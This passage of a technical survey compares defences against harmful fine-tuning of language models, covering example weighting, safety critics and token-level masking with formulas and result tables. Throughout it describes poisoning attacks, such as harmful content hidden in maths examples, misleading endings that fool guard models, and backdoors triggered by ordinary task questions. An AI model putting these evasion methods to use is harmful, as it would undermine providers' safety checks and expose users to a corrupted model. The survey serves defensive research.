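Answer length also complicates the weighting, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to be less probable than short ones. Nguyen and colleagues assume for simplicity that the answers in a batch have similar lengths. If a provider applied the formula as written to answers of very different lengths, gaps of 10 between scores would be common. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, one short answer could receive nearly all the weight in its batch.

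### Preparing the model to judge

The scores are useful only if the model is clearly more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer before fine-tuning begins. Antibody therefore starts with a round of safety training, which the provider runs once for all customers. It uses the alignment dataset and a second dataset with harmful answers to the same prompts.

Its first aim is to make the loss on harmful answers flat, meaning that small changes to the parameters barely affect it. Nguyen and colleagues measure the opposite, sharpness, as the most that this loss could fall if the parameters moved a distance of at most $\rho$:

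$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

If the harmful loss is 3.0 and a move of that size could bring it down to 1.0, the sharpness is 2.0. In practice, the provider estimates the minimum with a single gradient step. Each update of the safety training then follows the direction

$$\delta = \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \xi - \frac{\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}},\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}\rangle}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}\|^2}\right\}$$

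where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on safe answers and $\xi$ sets how fast the sharpness has to fall. If ordinary safety training already reduces the sharpness fast enough, $\lambda$ is 0. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is just large enough to make up the difference. With a constant $\lambda$, this is the update that Booster uses. Letting $\lambda$ vary also improved Booster itself, lowering its harmful score on AGNews from 15.9 to 9.0.

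Flatness means that harmful examples have small gradients when the customer's training starts. In the experiments, these gradients were smaller than those of benign examples, which was not true after ordinary safety training. But small gradients can add up over many steps, so the defence also adds weights.

### When the data changes the judge

The weights have a weakness that a fixed filter doesn't, because the customer's data changes the model that scores it. If harmful examples make compliance more probable, their scores rise, they gain weight, and they change the model faster. In the batch above, raising the last example's score from −3 to 0 would increase its weight from 0.003 to 0.05. At a score of 2, its weight would be 0.30, the same as for each of the two most trusted examples.

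Antibody counters this by simulating the drift during safety training. At each step, the provider moves a copy of the model a short distance in the direction that makes harmful answers more probable:

$$\theta_{\text{pert}} = \theta - \rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\|}$$

It then measures how improbable this copy finds the stock refusals to harmful prompts, and adds the result to the training loss:

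$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\sum_{x}\log \pi_{\theta_{\text{pert}}}(y_r \mid x)$$

The goal is a model that still assigns high probability to refusals after harmful data has begun to change it. Harmful examples would then keep their low scores, and the feedback would favour benign examples, whose scores rise as the model learns the customer's task.

### How well Antibody works

The main experiments trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples (700 for AlpacaEval), 20% of them harmful. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that some common BeaverTails subsets share examples between safety training, attack and test, so they built three sets that do not overlap. One of the defences they compared is Lisa, which alternates between safe data and the customer's data while limiting how far the model can move. The harmful scores were:

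| Training | SST2 | AGNews | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended SFT | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 | 39.5 | 33.6 |
| Booster | 14.3 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 36.9 | 19.0 |
| Lisa | 22.9 | 20.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| Antibody | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 24.2 | 7.0 |

Compared with undefended training, Antibody performed better on the first three customer tasks and about three points worse on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, its harmful score stayed between 0.9 and 1.3 as the share of harmful examples rose from 5% to 25%, while Booster's reached 13.5. The researchers did not test higher shares, where batches would contain fewer benign examples to receive the weight.

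The ablation on GSM8K adds one part of the defence at a time:

| Version | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended SFT | 23.94 | 10.90% |
| With flatness | 13.02 | 16.00% |
| With flatness and weights | 4.44 | 13.83% |
| With flatness, weights and simulated drift | 1.24 | 15.07% |

Each part helps, and the weights remove about two thirds of the harm that remains after the flatness training. They also lower accuracy by about two points, which fits the concern that the method gives less weight to hard but harmless examples. The table has no row for the weights applied to a model with ordinary safety training, so it doesn't show how much a provider would gain from adding them to an existing model.

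Combining two older methods gives results close to Antibody's. When Nguyen and colleagues prepared Llama-2-7B with Booster and then fine-tuned it with Lisa, the average harmful score over SST2, AGNews and GSM8K was 1.8, compared with 1.3 for Antibody. On Gemma2-9B the combination did better, averaging 2.7 against Antibody's 4.7, because Antibody scored 11.3 on SST2.

### The weak result on AlpacaEval

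Antibody's score of 24.2 on AlpacaEval is more than twice Lisa's, and neither the paper nor its appendix explains why. The run used a single random seed, so some of the gap could be chance, but 24.2 is so far from the other three scores that chance seems unlikely to explain all of it.

AlpacaEval training also ran for 100 epochs instead of 20, but this is probably not the main reason either. With 700 examples and batches of 16, that is about 4,400 steps. In a separate test, a model trained with Antibody on 1,000 GSM8K examples for 100 epochs, about 6,250 steps, kept a harmful score below 10.

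The kind of data seems a more likely cause. A film review has one correct label, and the model soon learns to give it a very high probability. An open-ended question has many good answers, so the model still gives the particular wording in the customer's file a fairly low probability. Benign scores would then be lower and more spread out, and some harmful examples could score above them.

Lisa also keeps training on safe examples throughout, whereas Antibody uses none once the customer's job starts. Booster uses none at that stage either, and scored 36.9. BDS, which mixes in safe examples, scored 2.3 on AlpacaEval in its own experiments, though with half the share of harmful examples. If Antibody's weights fail, nothing in its training data counteracts the harmful examples. Adding safe examples would be a simple way to test this explanation.

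### How far the protection against drift goes

Adding the simulated drift lowered the harmful score on all three tasks where Nguyen and colleagues tested it, for example from 3.6 to 1.5 on SST2. They also mixed in 100 openly harmful examples from the study by Qi and colleagues, a different source from the safety training data. The judge generally scored the harmful examples lower than the benign ones before fine-tuning, and the gap was wider afterwards, so on this data the judge improved during training. Nguyen and colleagues report only the judge's scores for this test, not how harmful the trained model was.

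Antibody's protection weakens at higher learning rates. Its main experiments use a rate of 0.00001, and its harmful score rises sharply at 0.0001, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The main GradShield experiments used this higher rate, so it is not an extreme setting. A provider can cap the learning rate, but some customers would then need to train for longer to learn their task.

Simulating one step of drift also does little for a model that has moved much further. The researchers added the refusal loss to Booster, which doesn't weight batches, and varied the number of examples while keeping 20% of them harmful. Adding the loss lowered the harmful score from 9.1 to 5.3 with 1,000 examples, but raised it from 44.5 to 48.5 with 2,500. They respond that the loss is meant to support the weights, not to work alone. This is fair, but it means that the weights have to keep the drift small for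 the refusal loss to keep the weights accurate.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that a defence which resists the early part of an attack will resist less as training continues. Its experiments include Booster but not Antibody, and they assume an attacker who has the model's weights and trains only on harmful data. A provider that hosts the fine-tuning can at least limit the number of training steps.

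### Harmful answers to prompts the model would not refuse

The refusal in Antibody's ratio depends only on the prompt. The formula suggests that an innocent-looking prompt will produce a large ratio even when the customer's answer is harmful and fairly improbable, because the model assigns a very low probability to refusing such a prompt. The paper doesn't test this.

Suppose a harmful answer has a log-probability of −20. If the prompt is plainly dangerous and the stock refusal has a log-probability of −2, the score is −18 and the example has almost no influence. If the prompt is harmless and the refusal has a log-probability of −25, the same answer scores 5 and could get a higher weight than an ordinary benign example.

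The score is therefore good at detecting when a customer is teaching the model to answer prompts it would refuse, but it doesn't reliably show whether the answer itself is harmful. It would probably miss the harmless-looking examples that He and colleagues found to weaken safety, because the model has no reason to refuse those prompts. The flatness training might still help, but only if the gradients of these examples resemble those of openly harmful ones.

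The same reasoning suggests that fine-tuning will work less well for some honest customers. A hospital might upload questions about overdoses, or a security firm questions about malware. If the model tends to refuse these questions, the examples the customer most needs will get the lowest weights.

### A separate critic that tightens the training

A provider can avoid the drift by taking the score from something that the customer's data does not change. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, use a safety critic, which gives each training step a risk signal $s$ between 0 and 1. This signal sets the balance between two losses:

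$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s, \qquad \alpha = 1-\beta$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions differ from those of a reference model. The reference is a fixed copy of the model from before fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues set $\beta_{\min}$ to 0.1 and $\beta_{\max}$ to 0.9. A signal of 0.05 gives $\alpha = 0.86$ and $\beta = 0.14$, so the model mostly learns from the customer's answer. A signal of 0.95 swaps the two weights, so the model mostly stays close to the reference.

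Unlike Antibody's weights, $s$ doesn't depend on how examples in the batch compare with each other, so an entirely harmful dataset would get a high signal at every step. The model would still learn a little, because $\alpha$ never falls below 0.1 and the divergence exerts no pull until the model starts to move. But the pull grows as the model moves away.

The formula has one $\beta$ for each step, so every example in a batch gets the same balance. If $s$ were the average risk of 16 examples, one certainly harmful example among 15 safe ones would raise $\beta$ only from 0.10 to 0.15. Scoring and regularising each example separately would avoid this, and the paper allows for either per-batch or per-example scores.

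Goel and colleagues propose two critics. One is a linear classifier that predicts whether a request is harmful from the reference model's activations at the end of the prompt. It scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 90% of the time. The other is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which grades answers from both the reference model and the model in training on a scale from 1 to 5.

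The paper is inconsistent about when the provider computes these scores. In the main text, the judge grades answers just before each update, but in the appendix, the provider calculates all scores once, before training. The timing matters for the judge, because scores computed before training can't reflect what the model learns during it. It doesn't affect the classifier, whose scores come from a frozen model and are always the same for a given prompt.

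### What the critic catches and misses

Goel and colleagues trained five models on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs, and in a separate experiment on GSM8K. They measured the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Harmful data, undefended | Harmful data, A-Reg | GSM8K, undefended | GSM8K, A-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
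| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 29.0% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 3.7% | 12.3% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 5.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 9.1% | 14.0% | 13.3% |

On openly harmful data, A-Reg kept every model close to its original rate. Full fine-tuning defeated BDS in a later test but made little difference to A-Reg's rates, which ranged from 2.3% to 9.3%. Over five sets of harmful requests, the average harmful score was 6.5 with A-Reg and 62.9 without a defence.

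The critic contributes little to the result on harmful data. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.9 and no critic, the rates were 6.7% on Llama 3.2 3B and 9.3% on Qwen2.5 3B, almost the same as in the table. This is expected, because the signal is always high when every example is harmful. The critic should matter more for mixed data, where a fixed $\beta$ of 0.9 would also stop the model from learning the customer's task.

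The GSM8K columns are more worrying, because with A-Reg, three of the five models were less safe after training on school maths than after training on 300 harmful examples. This is likely because the critic rates maths problems as safe, so $\beta$ stays near its minimum and the model is free to drift. The rating is accurate for the text but misses the effect of training on it. The undefended rates also show that training on maths data can make a model less safe, as He and colleagues found.

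Two further attacks fit this pattern. The backdoor attack uses openly harmful prompts, which a critic can recognise even with a trigger attached. On Llama 3.1 8B, A-Reg reduced the attack's success rate with the trigger from 91.7% to 3.7%. The other attack uses 100 examples to teach the model a new identity that obeys every instruction, but the requests in those examples can be harmless. A-Reg lowered this attack's success rate on Qwen2.5 7B only from 22.8% to 16.0%.

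For ordinary instruction data with 1% to 9% harmful examples, the paper reports attack success rates of 1% to 9%, against 63% to 95% without a defence. Answer quality was slightly lower than with undefended training in 21 of 25 comparisons, by at most six percentage points. The paper also gives success rates for a rival defence that limits changes to the first few tokens. On three of the five models, its rate is exactly 4.00 points higher than A-Reg's in 14 of 15 cases. Separate training runs would hardly ever produce this pattern, so the table may contain an error. Its safety figures need checking and are weak evidence for either defence.

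Goel and colleagues also show that, under simplified assumptions, the damage from an imperfect critic is at most proportional to $\mathbb{E}[|s-r|]$, the average difference between the critic's signal and the true risk (here $r$ is the risk, not Antibody's score). This average can be small even when the critic misses every harmful example. If 1% of the examples are harmful and the critic gives them all a signal of 0 instead of 1, but is right about the rest, the average difference is only 0.01.

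Neither critic grades the answer in the customer's file. The classifier receives only the prompt, so a harmful answer to an innocent question would get a low signal, much as it would get a high weight from Antibody. The judge grades what the models write. The reference model would presumably answer an innocent question harmlessly, and so would the model in training until it had learned from the harmful example. A judge that keeps grading during training could detect the change then, after some of the damage, while one that graded everything in advance would miss it. A provider could partly fix this by having the judge grade the customer's answer too, but that would bring back the mistakes of an ordinary content filter.

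## Suppressing harmful tokens inside an example

BDS and Antibody give each example a single weight, which multiplies the gradient of every token in the answer. This works badly when one answer contains both useful and harmful text. Suppose 150 tokens of an answer solve a maths problem and 50 explain how to commit a crime. A weight of 0.1 cuts the gradient from both parts by nine tenths, and a weight of 1 leaves both unchanged. If every example in the dataset is like this, the defence has no benign examples to shift weight to.

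Token-level methods put the factor inside the sum over tokens instead:

$$\nabla\ell = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

If $m_l$ is 1 for the maths tokens and 0 for the harmful ones, the model learns to produce only the maths tokens, though it still uses the harmful ones as context for later tokens. The difficulty is choosing $m_l$.

Mixed text is also common in data that no attacker has touched. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies removing medical text from pretraining data. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, while 37% were more than 10% medical.

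### Protecting the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) introduced Constrained SFT, the earliest of these methods. It builds on the observation that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the base model, which has no safety training, to start with a refusal phrase, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

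Harmful fine-tuning also changes the beginning most. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions moved furthest from the original at the first few tokens. Constrained SFT therefore limits how much those tokens can change. Leaving the prompt and earlier tokens out of the notation, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{2}{\beta_l}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_l\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

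where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The gradient is the ordinary one with each token's term multiplied by

$$m_l = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_l\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}\right)$$

At the start, the two models give each token the same probability, so $m_l$ is 1 and training is normal. As a token becomes more probable than it was originally, $m_l$ falls, and a larger $\beta_l$ makes it fall faster. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_l$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

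Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1. If it is the third token of the answer, $m_l$ is now about 0.02, so the model has almost stopped learning it. If it is the thirtieth, $m_l$ is still 0.89.

With 100 harmful examples, the defence reduced the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 88.9% to 4.6%. Against a backdoor, it reduced the rate with the trigger from 90.9% to 10.9%. It reduced performance only slightly on most customer tasks, though accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. On Gemma-1.1-7B, the attack success rate with harmful examples was even lower, at 1.9%, and GSM8K accuracy did not fall.

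The fixed positions are a weakness because harmful text can start after the first few tokens. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, tested Constrained SFT on harmful answers with a harmless-sounding opening added. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct then gave unsafe answers to 94.2% of the HEx-PHI requests, hardly better than the 95.5% without a defence.

### Scoring safety along the answer

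Peng and colleagues look for the harmful part instead of assuming where it is. They use an ordinary guard model, but run it on the unfinished answer every few tokens. Each time, they turn its preference for "safe" over "unsafe" into a score between 0 and 1:

$$v = \sigma(\text{logit}_{\text{safe}} - \text{logit}_{\text{unsafe}})$$

For an answer that refuses, then gives harmful instructions, then refuses again, the score rises, drops sharply and rises again.

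The score then sets the balance between two losses for each chunk of five tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k}\ \sum_{l\,\in\,\text{chunk }k}\Big[v_k\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(y_l) + (1-v_k)\,\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(y_l)\Big]$$

As in A-Reg, the first term trains the model on the customer's answer and the second keeps it close to the reference model. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a chunk scoring 0.95 gives weights of 0.95 and 0.025, so the model mostly learns the answer. A chunk scoring 0.05 gives weights of 0.05 and 0.475. The method differs from A-Reg mainly in that the balance can change within an answer and the guard model reads the customer's answer as well as the prompt.

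The main experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 2B as the guard model. Peng and colleagues report the share of safe answers to HEx-PHI, but the table gives the unsafe share, so lower is better. Before fine-tuning, the unsafe share was 24.6%.

| Training | Harmful data only | Harmful data, misleading ending | GSM8K, 5% harmful | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
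| Undefended SFT | 95.2% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 33.0% |
| Filtering with the guard model | 43.6% | 96.4% | 58.2% | 34.7% |
| Constrained SFT | 64.2% | not reported | 97.0% | 12.4% |
| Scoring along the answer | 27.9% | 29.1% | 14.6% | 36.4% |

The filter is a fair comparison because it uses the same guard model as the token-level method. The guard model missed only 3% of the harmful examples, but these still made the fine-tuned model noticeably less safe. Adding a misleading ending to the harmful examples raised the miss rate to 34%, and the filter then gave no protection on HEx-PHI. The ending made little difference to the token-level method because it comes too late to change the scores of earlier chunks. The token-level method also remained effective when the harmful examples had answers with a harmless-sounding opening, and 21.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers were unsafe in that case.

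Constrained SFT does much worse here than in the paper that introduced it. Peng and colleagues suspect that its values of $\beta_l$ need tuning for each model. When they tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models it was designed on, the unsafe share was only 13.3%. Their own method also has a setting to tune, $\lambda$, and raising it from 0.5 to 2 on GSM8K with 5% harmful data doubled the unsafe share to 28.8%.

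The paper also proves an upper bound on the harmfulness $H$ of the trained model:

$$H(\pi_\theta) \le H(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\varepsilon} + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average divergence between the two models' answers, and $\delta$ is the guard model's worst-case miss rate. The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because one step in the proof already gives the same bound without $\delta$ for a model trained in any way. The theorem therefore shows only that a model close to a safe one is fairly safe. Even when $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the bound allows harmfulness to rise by 20 percentage points.

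A guard model scores all the text so far, not just the latest chunk. It might therefore give a bad score to harmless maths that follows a harmful passage, or a good score to a short harmful passage that follows a lot of maths. The second error is more worrying because An and colleagues found that guard models were much less likely to block harmful content placed inside maths examples.

### When the reference model reads the harmful text

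Keeping the model close to a reference model helps only if the reference model's predictions are safe. During training, the reference model predicts each token of a harmful answer from all the earlier ones, which can raise the probability it assigns to further harmful tokens. Qi and colleagues found that when they supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 51.5% of the time.

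Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this with PACT, a method described in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. They compare the safety-trained and base versions of Qwen2.5-7B on harmful questions and pick the 50 vocabulary tokens whose probability safety training raised the most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". During fine-tuning, PACT keeps the model's predictions for those 50 tokens close to the reference model's at every position in the answer, and leaves other tokens largely free. The reference signal combines predictions made with and without the customer's prompt, because those made without it are less affected by a harmful context.

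To test whether the tokens matter, Wang and colleagues made all 50 more probable in the base model, without training it. The attack success rate fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas with 50 random tokens it was 35.0%. This suggests that they do matter, but pushing a model towards "I" and "cannot" at every step could also produce broken text that a judge would count as safe. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model can comply or refuse without them to some extent.

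In the experiments, up to 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. With PACT, attack success rates were 5.75% to 9.27% on StrongReject, a public set of harmful requests, and 13.5% to 29.5% on HarmBench.

### Selecting tokens instead of whole examples

A more direct test of whether tokens are the right unit comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*. (This Li is not the one behind LARF.) Their method, TOSS, trains one copy of the model on harmful data and another on good examples of ordinary tasks. It scores every token in the customer's answers by

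$$s_l = \log\pi_{\text{harm}}(y_l) - \log\pi_{\text{task}}(y_l)$$

and sets $m_l$ to 0 for the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. A token with probability 0.3 under the harmful model and 0.03 under the task model scores 2.3, while one that both models find equally likely scores 0.

Li and colleagues tested TOSS on the same data as SEAL and used the same kind of win rate against an undefended model, with GPT-4o as the judge. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate on HEx-PHI was 87.5% for TOSS and 68.8% for SEAL. On ordinary requests, it was 68.4% for TOSS and 57.4% for SEAL.

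They also averaged the TOSS scores over each example and removed the worst examples entirely. This did substantially worse than masking single tokens, but the comparison may overstate the advantage of masking. Every method discarded 10% of the data, and about a fifth of the examples were potentially unsafe, so removing whole examples had to leave many of those in.

In the same experiments, masking the first five tokens of every answer made the model safer but worse at ordinary tasks, because those tokens also carry useful information. Later tokens, including some that looked innocuous, also moved the model towards harmful behaviour. Masking the worst 10% of tokens across the whole dataset worked better than masking 10% of the tokens in each answer, because the worst tokens are concentrated in harmful answers.

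### A safe and a misaligned reference model

Dual-Reference SFT, which An and colleagues propose for mixed examples, also compares two models, but one is the original safety-trained model. The other is a deliberately misaligned copy, which the provider makes by training the original for one epoch on 2,500 harmful answers. The two models should assign similar probabilities to ordinary text, but the misaligned copy should assign much higher probabilities to harmful text.

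The method adapts direct preference optimisation, a form of training that uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. A customer's file has no such pairs, so the two reference models supply the contrast. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_{\text{safe}} - \eta\, r_{\text{mis}})\big), \qquad r_{\text{safe}} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y_l)}, \quad r_{\text{mis}} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{mis}}(y_l)}$$

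The control value $\eta$ is different for each token and depends only on the two reference models:

$$\eta = 1 - 4\min\left\{\frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y_l)+\pi_{\text{mis}}(y_l)},\ \frac{1}{2}\right\}$$

It runs from −1, for tokens that look safe, to nearly 1, for tokens that look harmful. Both $r_{\text{safe}}$ and $r_{\text{mis}}$ contain $\log\pi_\theta$, so differentiating the loss gives the ordinary gradient for each token multiplied by

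$$m_l = (1-\eta)\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\eta\, r_{\text{mis}} - r_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

An and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, so the sigmoid's input is almost always close to 0 and its output close to 0.5. This gives $m_l \approx (1-\eta)/2$.

For a token with a probability of 0.02 under the safe model and 0.4 under the misaligned one, the fraction is 0.02/0.42, or about 0.048, so $\eta$ is about 0.81 and $m_l$ is about 0.095. The update for this token shrinks to roughly a tenth of its normal size. If both models give a token the same probability, the fraction is 0.5, $\eta$ is −1 and $m_l$ is 1, so the update is unchanged.

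Smaller differences have a fairly mild effect. A token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 keeps two thirds of its update. The factor never falls below 0, so the method can stop the model from learning a harmful token but doesn't train it to avoid that token.

With $\beta$ this small, the factor hardly depends on the model in training, so in practice Dual-Reference SFT uses a fixed set of token weights that the provider can compute before training starts. This is an advantage over Antibody, whose weights can become wrong as harmful data changes the model that computes them. But unlike Constrained SFT, Dual-Reference SFT doesn't restrain a token more strongly once its probability has changed a lot. Raising $\beta$ to 0.1 changed little, lowering the attack success rate on one test from 14.3% to 13.4%.

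The method suppresses the early tokens of harmful answers most strongly. This fits the finding that a safety-trained model tends to continue a harmful answer once it has started. The two references then agree more, so later harmful tokens keep more of their influence. The method may therefore preserve the model's habit of refusing while still letting it learn much of the harmful content.

### Tests on mixed examples

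An and colleagues fine-tuned three models on examples that each combined an ordinary task with harmful content. The tasks were GSM8K and Samsum, a set of conversations to summarise. The harmful content came from BeaverTails or from the 2023 study by Qi's group, with HEx-PHI as the test in the second case. All harmful content was separate from the data used to train the misaligned reference. The attack success rates were:

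| Model and data | Undefended SFT | Lisa | Constrained SFT | Dual-Reference SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K + HEx-PHI | 42.2% | 22.7% | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K + BeaverTails | 37.7% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Samsum + HEx-PHI | 77.2% | 65.5% | 74.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K + HEx-PHI | 81.2% | 57.7% | 51.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K + BeaverTails | 54.5% | 41.4% | 48.7% | 26.5% |
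| Qwen2.5-7B, Samsum + HEx-PHI | 83.3% | 62.7% | 74.1% | 40.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K + HEx-PHI | 91.5% | 72.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K + BeaverTails | 59.7% | 52.1% | 50.7% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, Samsum + HEx-PHI | 90.0% | 82.4% | 82.7% | 75.4% |

Dual-Reference SFT has the lowest rate in every row, and it scored at most about four points below undefended training on the customer's task. But a provider could reasonably release the model in only the first two rows. In the other seven, the model fulfilled between 19.0% and 75.4% of harmful requests.

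Samsum was the hardest task for every model, possibly because the misaligned reference model learned from harmful answers to direct questions. It may therefore differ less from the safe model when the harmful text appears alongside a summary.

Mixing harmful content into every example is an extreme test. The researchers also tried making only a small share of the examples harmful, using Qwen2.5-7B with GSM8K and HEx-PHI. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the attack success rate was 51.5% without a defence and 29.6% with Dual-Reference SFT. At 1%, the rates were 31.8% and 16.3%. Cutting the share from 100% to 5% lowered the defended model's attack success rate only slightly, from 33.3% to 29.6%.

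The method works much better on ordinary harmful data, where each harmful answer is a separate example. Across the three models, it reduced the attack success rate from 87.8%–95.1% without a defence to 1.8%–3.9% on HEx-PHI, and from 62.5%–64.5% to 8.8%–17.0% on BeaverTails.

The comparison makes older defences look weaker than they are. An and colleagues ran the Llama and Qwen tests without warm-up, a short period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises gradually. When they added ten steps of warm-up for Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary harmful data, the rate fell from 25.2% to 6.1% for Constrained SFT and from 60.9% to 17.8% for Lisa. (The paper's text describes the opposite effect, but the lower figure for Constrained SFT is close to the 4.6% reported in the original Constrained SFT paper.) Dual-Reference SFT stayed at 2.1%. The provider controls the learning rate, so it could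 turn warm-up on.

The baselines didn't include any of the reweighting methods or the method of Peng and colleagues, which also works within an answer. BDS and Antibody would probably struggle when every example is mixed, for the reason given at the start of this section. They might do quite well when only 5% or 1% of examples are mixed, because they could give those examples less weight and lose little useful data, but nobody has yet run that comparison.

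### Backdoors and harm that the reference does not cover

The mixed examples can also create a backdoor. An and colleagues added examples in which the model refuses plain harmful requests, so the model learned to comply only when a harmful request was paired with the customer's kind of task. Any GSM8K question could then act as the trigger, which makes this backdoor harder to look for than one triggered by a fixed phrase.

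| Model and harmful data | Undefended SFT, triggered | Constrained SFT, triggered | Dual-Reference SFT, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, HEx-PHI | 85.5% | 67.6% | 26.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, BeaverTails | 74.8% | 68.4% | 49.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, HEx-PHI | 91.2% | 80.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, BeaverTails | 71.3% | 64.2% | 38.5% |

Without the trigger, no model exceeded 1.8%, so a test with plain harmful requests would miss the backdoor. With the trigger, the defended Llama model's rates are far above the 1.3% and 2.9% it had in the earlier test, although the harmful content came from the same sources. This may be because the triggered requests look more like the training examples.

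Scoring along the answer did better against a more conventional backdoor with a fixed trigger. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, 10.3% of answers to HEx-PHI prompts with the trigger were unsafe, compared with 69.1% without a defence. They didn't test a backdoor built from mixed examples, so this doesn't show that their method would handle one.

An and colleagues also acknowledge that their method depends on the misaligned reference covering the kind of harm in the customer's data. If the reference has never learned a type of harmful answer, it may give those tokens about the same probability as the safe model does. Then $\eta$ is close to −1 and the model being fine-tuned learns them at full strength. The amount of data used to train the reference seems to matter less than its coverage. Cutting it from 2,500 harmful answers to 500 raised the attack success rate on BeaverTails only from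 14.3% to 15.1%, though with 250 the rate reached 19.8%.

Harmless-looking data raises a similar problem, because it may contain no tokens to which a misaligned model assigns especially high probability. After training on Samsum with no harmful data added, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 22.1% without a defence and 2.1% with Dual-Reference SFT. For Gemma-3-4B the rates were 24.8% and 13.6%, and for Qwen2.5-7B they were 20.5% and 14.2%.

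The paper notes that if the two references were identical, the method would reduce to Constrained SFT. This version would use a $\beta_l$ of 0.002 at every position, while the original uses up to 2 on the tokens it protects. At 0.002, a token whose probability had risen a hundredfold would still keep more than 99% of its update, so the customer's model would have almost no protection.

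## Limiting what any example can change

Filters, example weights and token weights all depend on telling harmful data from harmless data. A provider can avoid having to do this by limiting how much any example can change the model. Constrained SFT does this mainly for the opening of each answer. Other methods keep training the model on safe answers, penalise changes to the model, correct the direction of those changes, or keep some internal quantity fixed. In principle, these methods can cope with harmful data that nobody recognises, but they also limit how much honest customers can change the model.

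### Mixing in safety examples

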